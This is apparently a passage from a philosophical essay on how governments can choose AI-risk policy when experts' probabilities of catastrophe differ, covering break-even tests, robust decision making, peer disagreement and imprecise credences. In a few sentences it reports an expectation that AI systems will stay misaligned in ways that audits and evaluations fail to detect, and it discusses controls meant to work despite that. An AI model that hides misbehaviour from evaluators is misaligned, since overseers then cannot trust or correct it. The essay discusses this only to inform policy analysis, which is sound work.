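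Mahtani thinks the sequence and planning proposals are the only serious replies left, and suggests a defender could say that not every series of actions counts as a sequence. Perhaps the person must see the actions as parts of one larger action, as she would with two bets offered together. This would leave her free to change her mind between unrelated decisions, but it would make a good deal depend on a vague boundary. The data centre and the stockpile are part of one larger action if they are in the same budget, and probably not if different departments handle them.

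### Incomplete preferences

The remaining reply denies that refusing both bets is always irrational. Levi accepted this consequence of his rule. According to Elga, Levi thought that requiring people to use the same probability every time would make their judgments too rigid. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and they defend rules that permit refusing both bets but don't require it.

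The argument for this reply starts with the difference between being undecided and being indifferent. If the ministry were indifferent between doing nothing and adopting moderate measures, it would choose the measures if they became slightly cheaper. But suppose their cost falls from 10 units to 5. Doing nothing is still better according to the sceptic and worse according to the concerned expert, so the ministry is still undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this resistance to small improvements to show that having no preference between two options doesn't mean valuing them equally.

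Anyone who can't rank some of her options can lose by a series of permissible steps, even when no probabilities are involved. Someone who can't rank a career in law against a career in music may give up a good legal post for an orchestra, and later leave the orchestra for a slightly worse legal post. The ministry could similarly cancel the discounted measures, do nothing, and later adopt them at full price, which would leave it 5 units worse off under every probability in its set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele conclude that if Elga's argument worked, it would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

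This is a good defence of the credal set as a state of opinion, but it is less reassuring as advice, since the ministry still loses the 5 units. Moss has argued that refusing both bets looks reasonable when the person has changed her mind in between, for example after a long time and some effort. That may excuse a ministry that refuses the data centre under one government and the stockpile under the next, but not one that refuses both within a week for opposite reasons.

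The ministry can avoid many such losses by deciding related questions together, because refusing both offers is then never permissible. This works only for decisions it can foresee. A ministry that always used one probability would accept at least one of the offers even if it had not foreseen the stockpile. Using a precise probability has this advantage even when the number is badly mistaken.

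## Which AI policies are justified across the whole range of expert estimates?

A ministry does not need a single probability of catastrophe if one policy beats its alternative at every probability in the set. To check this, it needs the policy's break-even probability, above which the policy does better than the alternative. If the break-even probability is below the set's lower probability, the sceptic who estimates 0.12% and the concerned expert who estimates 20% can both support the policy without settling their disagreement.

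### The break-even test

Suppose a policy costs c, cuts the risk by a fraction r, and brings other benefits b that have nothing to do with catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost D and has probability p, the policy's expected gain over doing nothing is

p·r·D + b − c,

and its break-even probability is

(c − b) / (r·D).

For example, a measure might cost 0.01 units, cut the risk of a 1,000-unit catastrophe by 1%, and have no other benefits. It breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 0.01/10, or 0.1%, which is just below the sceptic's estimate. The sceptic expects a gain of 0.002 units and the concerned expert expects 1.99, so both favour the measure, though the sceptic only slightly. The moderate and strict measures from the previous section break even at 2.5% and 7.5% compared with doing nothing, so the sceptic would reject both.

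A policy can be justified across the whole range of expert estimates and still be much too weak. If the probability is 20%, the cheap measure lowers the expected loss only from 200 units to about 198, while strict measures would lower it to 100. A concerned expert who settles for the cheap measure instead of strict ones accepts about 98 units more expected loss.

One extreme sceptic can still block the measure. If an expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01%, the measure's effect on that risk is worth only 0.001 units, so it would need other benefits worth at least 0.009 units to cover its cost.

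The answer can also depend on what a policy is compared with. Suppose the ministry has already adopted moderate measures, which cut the risk by 40%. The cheap measure can then reduce only the remaining 60% of the risk, so its break-even probability rises to 0.17% and the sceptic opposes it.

### Disagreement about costs and effects

These calculations assume that everyone agrees on what a policy costs and how well it works. Experts will have their own figures for both, and a ministry should ask for them. At a cost of 0.01, the measure has to cut the risk by at least 0.83% to satisfy the sceptic, but only by 0.005% to satisfy the concerned expert. A sceptic who thinks the measure costs twice as much, or works half as well, will reject it.

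The experts most worried about catastrophe may see the least point in a safeguard. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a 2025 joint statement by two groups with different forecasts. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity. Both groups want ways of controlling AI systems that work even if the systems have the wrong goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such controls to help, but the *AI 2027* group expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

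Experts may even disagree about whether a policy raises or lowers the risk. In an invented example, a slowdown in AI development would cost 10 units. One expert thinks it would cut the risk by 40%, because safety researchers would have more time. Another thinks it would raise the risk by 10%, because development would move to less careful countries. If the probability of catastrophe without a slowdown is 20%, the first expects a net gain of 70 units and the second a net loss of 30. Even if the ministry knew that the probability was 20%, it would still need to judge how a slowdown would change it.

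### Proposals with support from both camps

The joint statement is useful evidence because the people who wrote it did not have to agree about catastrophe before agreeing about policy. They all want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and at the end of training, governments to strengthen whistleblower protections, and the public to learn about safety incidents quickly.

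The statement gives no probabilities of catastrophe, but the people who wrote it clearly disagree about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suspect that even the superforecasters' estimates may be far too high. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousandth of 15%, or 0.015%. They don't offer this as their own estimate, but at that probability the cheap measure above would not be justified.

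The table applies the test to six kinds of policy. The last two columns give considerations a ministry would have to estimate for itself.

| Policy | Position of the two groups | Benefits without a catastrophe | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Both want rapid disclosure | Other developers can fix the same fault | Companies may leave incidents out |
| Independent audits | Both support them | Customers learn whether a system works as claimed | Tests can miss dangerous behaviour |
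| Whistleblower protection | Both want it strengthened | Employees can expose fraud and ordinary negligence | Some reports will be mistaken |
| Security standards for developers | Not in the joint statement | Less theft of AI models and customers' data | Small developers may struggle with the cost |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | Both want audits during training, but the statement doesn't mention embedding | Earlier discovery of faults | Evaluators may lose their independence |
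| Deliberate slowdown | Not in the joint statement; Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting development | More time for workers and regulators to adapt | Useful products arrive later |

Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest policy to justify across the whole range of estimates. It costs little when nobody has anything to report, and fraud is worth exposing whatever the risk of catastrophe. If such benefits alone exceed the cost, the break-even probability of catastrophe is below zero, so even someone who thinks catastrophe is impossible can support the policy.

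The case for audits depends more on how well they work. The joint statement reports a shared expectation that AI systems will remain misaligned, meaning that they won't reliably behave as people intend, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. That is a reason to assume that audits would have only a small effect on the risk of catastrophe, and to ask whether finding ordinary faults would justify their cost. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a company and can watch training, might find more. But if the ministry already requires ordinary audits, the embedded evaluator's benefits beyond those audits have to cover the extra cost.

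When assessing security standards, the ministry should count only what the law adds to what companies would do anyway. A company already has a reason to protect a valuable model from thieves, but it has less reason to prevent the harm thieves might do to others with it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) similarly argues that companies invest too little in helping society cope with AI failures, because the costs fall on a few companies while the benefits are spread over many people.

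A deliberate slowdown is the hardest policy to justify across the whole range of estimates. Its drawbacks are likely to be large whatever the probability of catastrophe, while its benefits depend mostly on that probability and on whether slowing down reduces it. A slowdown may still be the right policy if the concerned expert is right, but its supporters can't count on the sceptic to agree.

Experts who agree on a kind of policy may also disagree on a specific law. A bill on incident reporting has to define an incident, set a deadline and fix a penalty. Experts who support incident reporting in principle may disagree about whether a particular version costs 0.01 units or 1 unit.

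### Whether to use the probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on these probabilities at all. They think a forecaster can justify an estimate to a doubter in only a few ways, and that none works for extinction from AI. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of superintelligent AI. Astronomers have never seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates small impacts to large ones. There is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, and experts' judgments differ by orders of magnitude.

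Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic forecasting record could reveal a habit of overestimating rare events, even though a good record on other questions would normally help to decide whose judgment to trust. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the quadratic one.

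The totals are this large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, which is still far too few to show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument is about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and in a liberal democracy that explanation should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is restricting open releases of AI models. This would hurt the people and companies who benefit from open models, and a forecaster's guess is a poor reason to give them. A break-even test doesn't address this, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains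 and who loses.

Keeping a set of probabilities answers only part of the objection. The ministry no longer has to claim that 10.06%, or any other average, is correct. But it still relies on the sceptic's 0.12%, which is as much a guess as the concerned expert's 20%. If that guess should have been 0.09%, the cheap measure is no longer worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". In the formula, that means setting the lower probability to zero, so other benefits must cover the whole cost.

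Permissive policies also rest on an assumption about the risk. Of the three policies in the previous section, doing nothing is best only if the probability of catastrophe is below 2.5%. A government that does nothing is acting as if the probability were that low, even if it refuses to name a number. If the true probability is 20%, doing nothing is 100 units worse than strict measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict freedom should carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable principle for a liberal state, but it only determines who has to persuade whom, and doesn't remove the downside of waiting. They also claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is surprisingly confident for an essay about how little anyone knows. Someone can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but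 that takes an argument, which they leave to a later essay.

### Precaution and the sceptic's veto

Under most precautionary principles, governments should act against a possible harm before the science is certain. The philosopher Martin Peterson prefers to treat precaution as a rule about what to believe. He thinks decision makers should consider the opinions of all experts, not just the most influential ones. He rejects combined probabilities because they look more precise than the evidence allows.

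Elkin replies that a set of probabilities avoids this problem. If one medical expert gives a treatment a 30% chance of working and another gives it 90%, averaging them to 60% makes the evidence seem to favour the treatment. Elkin thinks decision makers should keep both numbers. He suggests choosing with either Γ-maximin or a rule that permits an option only if it is best under every expert's probability.

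Requiring unanimity would rule out all three of the ministry's policies. The break-even test is easier to pass because a policy only has to beat one alternative, but every expert still has a veto. If the experts agree on a policy's costs and effects, and the policy lowers the risk, then the least worried expert's estimate decides whether it passes. Consulting more experts can therefore make it harder for a safety measure to pass but never easier, which is odd for a precautionary rule.

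The test also favours existing policy. A ministry can't justify adopting moderate measures to the sceptic, who thinks the probability is far below 2.5%, or repealing existing ones to the concerned expert. Two countries advised by the same two experts could therefore keep different policies indefinitely, just because they started with different ones.

### Testing policies against many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a broader method called robust decision making. Analysts use computers to test strategies against a very large number of plausible futures, to improve decisions rather than predictions (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*).

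Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate the method with Robalino and Lempert's 2000 study of climate policy. The study compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and the two together. Robalino and Lempert built a model of people and firms choosing how to use energy, then limited its uncertain inputs to plausible ranges. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent those that remained, and they calculated each policy's regret under every one. They found that adding a subsidy to the tax could help if people's preferences differed and either the technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. The last step of the method is to look for futures in which the recommended policy fails, and to revise the policy if necessary.

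A very small version of this analysis for the cheap AI measure could use probabilities of catastrophe of 0.12%, 2% and 20%, costs of 0.01 and 0.05, and cuts in the risk of 0.1%, 1% and 2%. The measure beats doing nothing in 13 of the 18 resulting futures. The five failures are more useful than the count of 13, which means little because it depends on which futures the analyst included. Four of the failures occur at a probability of 0.12%, and three of those have the higher cost. The ministry learns that the sceptic's support depends heavily on keeping the measure cheap, so it might look for a cheaper design before spending more time arguing about the probability of catastrophe.

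A realistic version would need models of how AI develops and how companies and governments respond. According to *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, work on AI scenarios has so far been much more illustrative than comprehensive. The sceptic and the concerned expert are also unlikely to accept the same model. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and working out solutions with the participants. This would help only if the experts think each other's models are worth including.

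### Good enough at the most probabilities

People who use Lempert's method often add a rule called robust satisficing, which picks the policy that does well enough across the widest range of futures, even if another policy would be best in more of them. Mogensen and Thorstad also apply this rule to sets of probabilities. The table shows, for each of the ministry's policies, over how many percentage points of the interval from 0.12% to 20% its expected loss is acceptable.

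| Largest acceptable expected loss | Do nothing | Moderate measures | Strict measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| 80 units | 40% | 58% | 50% |
| 100 units | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Each standard leads to a different policy. Lempert's method lets the decision maker choose the standard, so a ministry could pick the one that gives the answer it wants. The ministry should at least choose its standard before seeing the results.

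Mogensen and Thorstad worry instead that we can't say a policy is acceptable under more of the probabilities without measuring parts of the set, and that such a measure looks like the weighting a credal set is supposed to avoid. They tentatively reply that a measure is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is correct. People who think the opinion itself is indeterminate deny that any member is correct. The reply isn't available to those who say that the true probability is merely unknown, as writers on robust decision making often do.

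The choice of scale does not affect the ministry's result. Every policy's expected loss rises with the probability of catastrophe, so each policy is acceptable from 0.12% up to some limit, and the policy with the highest limit covers the widest range on any scale. The choice of scale does affect an older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, which picks the policy that is best over the largest part of the set. If the interval is measured in percentage points, the rule picks moderate measures, which are best over about 50% of it. If it is measured in ratios, the rule picks doing nothing, which is best over about 59%.

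Mogensen and Thorstad compare Starr's rule to an election in which each voter names only a favourite, so similar candidates can split the vote. If two versions of the moderate measures each did best over half of the range from 2.5% to 12.5%, each would cover about 25% of the interval in percentage points and lose to strict measures, which cover 38%. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so a second moderate policy takes no votes from the first.

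### Agreeing on what to do after a warning

People who disagree about a risk may still agree on what they would do if a particular warning appeared. Mengesha argues that policies based on forecasts tend to end in gridlock, when people can't agree on the assumptions, or in overconfidence, when they plan for a single future that doesn't happen. Mengesha recommends robust decision making for AI, along with a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

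A plan of this kind can pass the break-even test even when the same action would fail it today. Suppose the ministry commits itself to strict measures, at a cost of 60 units, but only if a certain warning sign appears. Both experts think the sign has a 60% chance of appearing in time if catastrophe is coming and a 0.5% chance if it isn't. (These figures are invented too.) Acting on a true warning saves 740 units, which is 80% of 1,000 minus the cost. The plan's expected gain over doing nothing is therefore

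p × 0.6 × 740 − (1 − p) × 0.005 × 60,

which is positive if p is above about 0.07%. Strict measures adopted immediately would break even only at 7.5%.

The sceptic can accept the plan because she knows the warning would raise her probability from 0.12% to about 12.6%, just enough to make strict measures her first choice among the three policies. The concerned expert would still prefer to act now, but the difference is fairly small. At a probability of 20%, the plan has an expected loss of about 111 units, compared with 100 for immediate strict measures and 200 for doing nothing.

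The advantage depends on a reliable warning that both experts read the same way, and AI safety tests may not provide one. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. If the false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 0.5%, the plan would break even at 0.27%, and the sceptic would refuse to sign it.

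## Should learning that experts disagree make your own credence imprecise?

Two experts can agree on how to respond to warnings but disagree about how likely catastrophe is. An official who has listened to both still has to decide what she believes. Suppose the sceptic says 0.12%, the concerned expert says 20%, and she considers them equally well informed. She could keep her earlier view, adopt an average such as 10.06%, treat the two reports as evidence and update by Bayes' rule, or take the whole set of probabilities as her own opinion.

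Philosophers usually discuss this question from the point of view of the people who disagree. In David Christensen's example, which Elkin and Pettigrew retell, one of several friends splitting a restaurant bill works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. They are epistemic peers, meaning they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen thinks each should lose confidence and give the two answers equal credence. Elga, who uses two bets to argue for precise credences, also defends giving peers' opinions equal weight.

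Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that peers who disagree may keep their original opinions. If one person's belief and her peer's contrary belief are equally strong evidence about who reasoned well, they cancel out, which leaves the evidence both started with. He later took the more moderate view that a person should sometimes hold firm and sometimes lose a lot of confidence, depending on all her evidence.

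Giving two answers equal credence differs from averaging them. Nobody at the restaurant should conclude that each person owes $44. Likewise, the official could be 50% confident that the evidence supports a 0.12% probability of catastrophe and 50% confident that it supports 20%. If she needs a single probability, the natural one is 10.06%, but she needn't think the evidence supports it.

### Elkin and Wheeler's case for the set

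Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that peers who disagree should adopt the set of their probabilities. They start from two conditions on any response to a disagreement. The first is that a new opinion should stay within the range of the peers' opinions. If two forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% and 90%, for example, neither has a reason to suspend judgment by moving to 50%, which both consider far too low.

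The second condition is that peers who agree that one event is irrelevant to another should preserve that judgment, unless learning of their disagreement changes someone's mind about it. Averaging violates this condition. In Elkin and Wheeler's example, one meteorologist gives rain tomorrow a 40% chance and a biased coin a 20% chance of landing heads today, while another gives 55% and 60%. Both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather. But the equal average makes the two events dependent, as it did with the two AI safeguards. It puts rain at 47.5% before the toss, about 51% after heads and 45% after tails. Anyone who adopted it should be willing to pay a small fee to learn how the coin landed, in order to forecast the weather better. Elkin and Wheeler find this absurd, and prefer to keep the two original functions. They allow the set to include averages as well, but don't require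 it.

They also describe a case in which peers agree that one event is irrelevant to another but should give up that view. Two urns have the same contents, either 99 red balls and one white or 99 white and one red. One peer is sure that the balls are mostly red, and the other is sure that they are mostly white. At first, each thinks that a draw from the first urn is irrelevant to what is in the second. Once they discover their disagreement, a single draw from the first urn becomes strong evidence about what is in the second.

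AI experts may be more like the peers with the urns than like the meteorologists, since they may disagree about both safeguards only because one of them thinks AI systems in general are harder to control. The argument against averaging is therefore strongest when the experts have a specific reason to think the events are unrelated.

Elkin and Wheeler also argue from betting prices. The concerned expert would pay up to $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. He then learns that an equally good judge would pay no more than 12 cents. They think he should lower his buying price to 12 cents because he may be overpaying. The sceptic would sell such a ticket for as little as 12 cents. She learns that her peer wouldn't sell below $20, so she should raise her selling price to match. Both would then buy for at most 12 cents and sell for at least $20, which are the credal set's buying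 and selling prices. According to Elkin and Wheeler, an expert who refuses to change her price accepts a risk of loss that her peer avoids, without any reason to think she is the better judge.

This argument is one-sided in the same way as the no-regrets condition. The concerned expert's willingness to pay $20 is also a sign that the sceptic misses a bargain by refusing to pay more than 12 cents. If a peer's opinion is a reason to decline a trade, it should sometimes be a reason to accept one too. Giving both kinds of reason equal weight would move the two experts towards a price between theirs, as defenders of averaging recommend. The argument supports caution in trading more than it supports a particular state of belief.

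### Treating the reports as evidence

Under the Bayesian approach, the official needs to estimate how likely each expert was to give that number if catastrophe is coming, and how likely if it isn't. Suppose she starts at 5%. She thinks the sceptic was twice as likely to say 0.12% if no catastrophe is coming, and the concerned expert was one and a half times as likely to say 20% if one is. Together, the reports multiply her odds by 1.5/2, or 0.75, which lowers her credence to 3.8%. If she thinks temperament explains both numbers, and each expert would have given the same number either way, she should stay at 5%.

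The difficulty is choosing those factors. *A new heuristic to update on the credences of others* proposes a shortcut called Upco, in which people multiply their own odds by everyone else's. *A new heuristic to update on the credences of others* acknowledges that it is mostly unclear when the assumptions behind this rule hold. They seem not to hold here. Starting from 5%, the official would get odds of

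(1/19) × (1/832) × (1/4) ≈ 1/63,000,

or about 0.002%, far below even the sceptic's estimate. Like Dempster's rule, Upco treats every probability below 50% as evidence against the claim.

If the official can't choose exact factors, she can use a range of them. Suppose she thinks the sceptic's report divides her odds by a factor between 1 and 10, and the concerned expert's report multiplies them by a factor in the same range. Her credence could then be anything from 0.5% to 34%. This credence is imprecise, but its bounds come from her uncertainty about the experts, not from the numbers they gave. Part of her range is above 20%, so it violates Elkin and Wheeler's first condition.

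### Does a precise credence claim too much?

The best-known argument for imprecise credences applies to evidence in general, not just disagreement. James Joyce and others argue that when the evidence doesn't favour one number over its neighbours, adopting one goes beyond the evidence. Carr (2019) describes two standard examples in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*. In Elga's example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. In Joyce's, you have a coin from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias, and you know nothing else about it.

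Most people would give the coin a 50% chance of landing heads. If you do so because you treat every bias as equally likely, you must also give a probability of 17/101 to getting fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, which is slightly more than the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether you know enough to say that betting on the die instead would be a mistake. Similarly, an official who adopts 10.06% must think a catastrophe slightly more likely than drawing the one winning ticket from a box of ten. Nothing in the experts' reports seems to support that comparison.

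The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Mark Kaplan as saying that if you have precise probabilities for everything, "you are not giving evidence its due". He thinks that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited time to calculate should sometimes not have exact probabilities when the evidence is poor. The encyclopedia also distinguishes evidence that is balanced because it is scarce from evidence that is balanced because it conflicts. Both may apply to AI catastrophe, since nobody has observed one and the experts disagree about the indirect evidence.

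Carr lists entrenched disagreement among experts with shared evidence as one of the cases that seem to call for imprecision, but she denies that any of these cases require it. On her view, a person can have a precise credence without making an exact claim about the world, because the precision belongs to her state of mind. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who has no idea of its bias may both give heads 50%. After three heads in a row, the first person stays at 50%, while the second, if she started by treating all biases as equally likely, moves to 80%. They began with the same credence in heads, but the second person's poorer evidence was reflected in her beliefs about the coin's bias.

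Carr also raises the old objection that a set with exact edges is as arbitrary as a single number. A defender of sets could avoid exact edges by giving some probabilities in the range more weight than others. But then the weights look like credences about which probabilities the evidence supports, and a person with a precise credence can have such credences too. Carr concludes that poor evidence calls for uncertainty about which credence is rational, not for a special kind of credence.

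She compares this to a promise to pay someone £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers. If he turns up in trousers that are almost neon yellow, it may be indeterminate whether she owes him the money. That doesn't oblige her to pay him in some indeterminate way.

The arbitrariness objection is weaker against a report of a panel's opinions, because the report can state who was on the panel. It is much less clear why the limits of the official's own credence should depend on whose estimates she happened to read.

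Carr's view has a gap too, because it doesn't specify which precise credence the official should have. Carr says it shouldn't, since the point is that nobody can be sure. She mentions Christensen's principle of averaging the credences that might be rational, weighted by how confident one is in each. For the official, this amounts to a linear pool of the two experts' numbers. But if the evidence doesn't favour a particular probability of catastrophe, it may not favour a particular weight either. Carr's reply shows that someone with a precise credence can respect poor evidence, but not that an official who can't settle on a weight is making a mistake.

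### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White devised a puzzle to show that imprecise credences lead to strange results. Suppose two experts give 20% and 80% to the claim that a company has secretly built a better AI system than any it has released, and you adopt the range 20–80%. A friend at the company knows the answer. She takes a fair coin and writes the true answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She has painted the coin so you can't tell which side is heads. She tosses it, and it lands with "yes" facing up.

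You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the company has the secret system, so you must have the same credence in both. Before the toss, you gave heads 50%. One option is to move to 50% on the secret system, but the toss seems to give you no evidence about the system. The other is to move to 20–80% on heads, even though you know the coin is fair and have just seen it land.

If you update every member of your set by Bayes' rule, your range of probabilities for heads widens. Let x be a member's probability that the company has the system. The coin lands "yes" if the answer is yes and it lands heads, which has probability x/2, or if the answer is no and it lands tails, which has probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2 whatever x is, so the probability of heads after seeing "yes" is (x/2)/(1/2), or x. After seeing "no" it would be 1 − x. Either way, your range for heads becomes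 20–80%, which is another case of dilation.

Joyce accepts this result. The fairness of the coin no longer settles your opinion about heads, because you have learned something that connects heads to a question on which you are undecided. This is less strange than it sounds, because someone with a precise credence of 20% in the secret system would also change their credence in heads, from 50% to 20% after seeing "yes" or to 80% after seeing "no".

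But that person can't predict which way she will move, whereas you know in advance that you will end up at 20–80%. This seems to violate Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which roughly requires you to adopt now any opinion you know you will have after learning more. Defenders of sets reply, as they do about dilation in general, that the two possible results give the same range but different sets. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, thinks that Joyce's account still leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Reflection. He concludes that defenders of imprecise credences must accept a precise credence in White's case unless they have a compelling reason to reject Reflection.

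The puzzle is much less troubling for the original pair of experts. If the friend knew whether a catastrophe was coming, seeing "yes" would move the official's range for heads to 0.12–20%, and seeing "no" would move it to 80–99.88%. She couldn't predict which would happen, and both experts would agree about the direction. The puzzle arises only if the range extends to both sides of 50%, so it gives her no reason to reject 0.12–20% in particular. It does count against any general rule that people should adopt the range of the experts they trust.

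### Scoring a range for accuracy

Some philosophers think that credences are rational only because of how close they come to the truth. They measure this closeness with rules such as the quadratic score, which penalises a credence by its squared distance from the outcome. It isn't obvious how to extend this score to a range of credences. The table shows three ways.

| Opinion | Penalty if there is a catastrophe | Penalty if there is none |
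|---|---|---|
| 10.06% | 0.809 | 0.010 |
| 0.12–20%, scored by the average of its ends' penalties | 0.819 | 0.020 |
| 0.12–20%, scored by whichever end does worse | 0.998 | 0.040 |
| 0.12–20%, scored by whichever end does better | 0.640 | 0.000001 |

Under the first two ways of scoring the range, 10.06% does better whatever happens. Under the third, the range does better whatever happens, but the third isn't a reasonable way to score. Even someone who knew that an event had a chance of exactly 10.06% would get a lower penalty by reporting 0.12–20%, and someone who reported 0–100% on every question would get a perfect score. Under a reasonable score, a range can at best tie with some precise credence.

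In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a closely related result. Under standard conditions, no score that gives each forecast a single real number is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts, where a strictly proper score is one on which everyone expects her own opinion to do better than any other. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) generalise the result slightly and use it to argue that Joyce's view that accuracy makes credences rational is incompatible with his view that credences should sometimes be imprecise. Miriam Schoenfield argues that if accuracy is all that matters, a person is never required to have an imprecise credence, because some precise one would do at least as well.

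If a range ties with a precise credence, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield point out in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that, on the standard approaches, a person could therefore switch back and forth between them without new evidence. They develop an alternative on which it is always irrational to move arbitrarily from a precise opinion to an imprecise one, but the reverse can be rational. On this view, an official whose credence ranges from 0.12% to 20% might reasonably settle on 8%, but an official at 8% would need a reason to adopt a range. Learning that two experts disagree could be such a reason, since it is new evidence.

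Others reply that an imprecise opinion shouldn't have a single score. *Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences* argues that the accuracy arguments fail if an imprecise credence is indeterminate among several precise ones. Each member of the set then has its own penalty, and there may be no correct way to combine the penalties. The paper also adopts the philosopher William James's view that people can value accuracy in different ways. One person may care most about avoiding confident errors, while another will risk errors for the chance of being confidently right.

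*Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* examines different measures of accuracy for imprecise credences and different rules for choosing between credences, and finds that only some combinations recommend imprecision. The accuracy results therefore make it hard to argue that the official must adopt a set of probabilities, unless respecting the evidence is a separate goal from being accurate. They don't show that adopting a set would be irrational, but they also give her no reason to use 0.12% and 20% as its bounds.

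### Why the experts disagree

The official's best response depends on why the experts disagree. If they have read the same material and one has made a mistake in reasoning, the case resembles the restaurant bill. She should have them check each other's work, and until they do, she has some reason to take both answers seriously. Elkin and Wheeler's first condition is also most plausible here. They reject Christensen's view that a doctor who is 97% confident in a dose should become more confident when a colleague says 96%. If both doctors read the same chart, the colleague's slightly lower confidence seems a poor reason to become more confident, though a second opinion reduces the chance of a slip.

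The condition is much less plausible when the experts have private evidence. One AI expert may have seen an unreleased system misbehave, while another has seen good results from a new safety method. Their combined evidence might support a probability outside the range of their individual estimates. An official who just adopts that range discards this information. She should ask them to share what they know, and if they can't, she should estimate what their private evidence is likely to be and update on it.

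Experts may also disagree about which considerations count. One expert may rely mostly on how slowly the world has changed in the past, while another gives more weight to a theoretical argument about what advanced AI systems would do. Sharing evidence won't settle this, because each already knows about the other's evidence and gives it little weight. The official can't easily estimate how likely each expert was to reach their probability if catastrophe is coming, since that depends on which way of reasoning is better. A set of probabilities is most attractive in this case. So is Carr's alternative, because the official doesn't know what the evidence supports.

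Disagreements about AI risk probably have all of these sources. The official can first try to remove the errors and pool the private evidence, then consider using a set of probabilities for any disagreement that remains. If she adopts a set, she still has to learn from later events. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise probability in epistemology*, defends imprecise probabilities as a response to peer disagreement but admits that they have shortcomings for learning from experience.

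### Are experts on AI risk peers?

Under the strict definition of epistemic peers, people who disagree about AI risk mostly aren't peers. Staff at AI companies have evidence that outsiders lack. Even in the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put in more than twice as many hours as the median concerned participant. The two groups also had different skills, since most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

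The official may still have good reason to trust the two kinds of expert about equally. In the tournament, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over all the settled questions, although the AI experts did better on AI. To trust them about equally, she only needs to believe that she can't tell which kind is more reliable on this question. This is a weaker condition than peerhood, which would require her to believe they are exact equals, and she can change her mind if she learns more about them.

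The experts themselves are in a harder position. Christensen thinks a person should judge a peer's reliability without relying on her own reasoning about the question in dispute. On this view, a sceptic can't dismiss the concerned expert as a poor judge just for saying 20%. She can look at credentials and past forecasts, but these are weak evidence about who is better at judging an unprecedented risk. If the two experts also disagree about how much such records matter, there may be little neutral evidence left.

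Jennifer Lackey rejects Christensen's rule. In her example, a colleague denies over coffee that 2 + 2 = 4. She thinks you should then doubt that he is your peer rather than doubt your arithmetic. Her reasoning helps with the most extreme answers. A forecaster who gives extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero is claiming a certainty that no evidence could support, so the official has a reason to leave that forecaster out of her set. She has no similar reason to leave out the sceptic at 0.12%, who gives a low estimate but allows for being wrong.

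### If the evidence allows more than one answer

Philosophers also disagree about whether one body of evidence can justify different opinions. Richard Feldman proposed the uniqueness thesis, that any body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards a claim. Permissivists hold that the same evidence sometimes justifies several.

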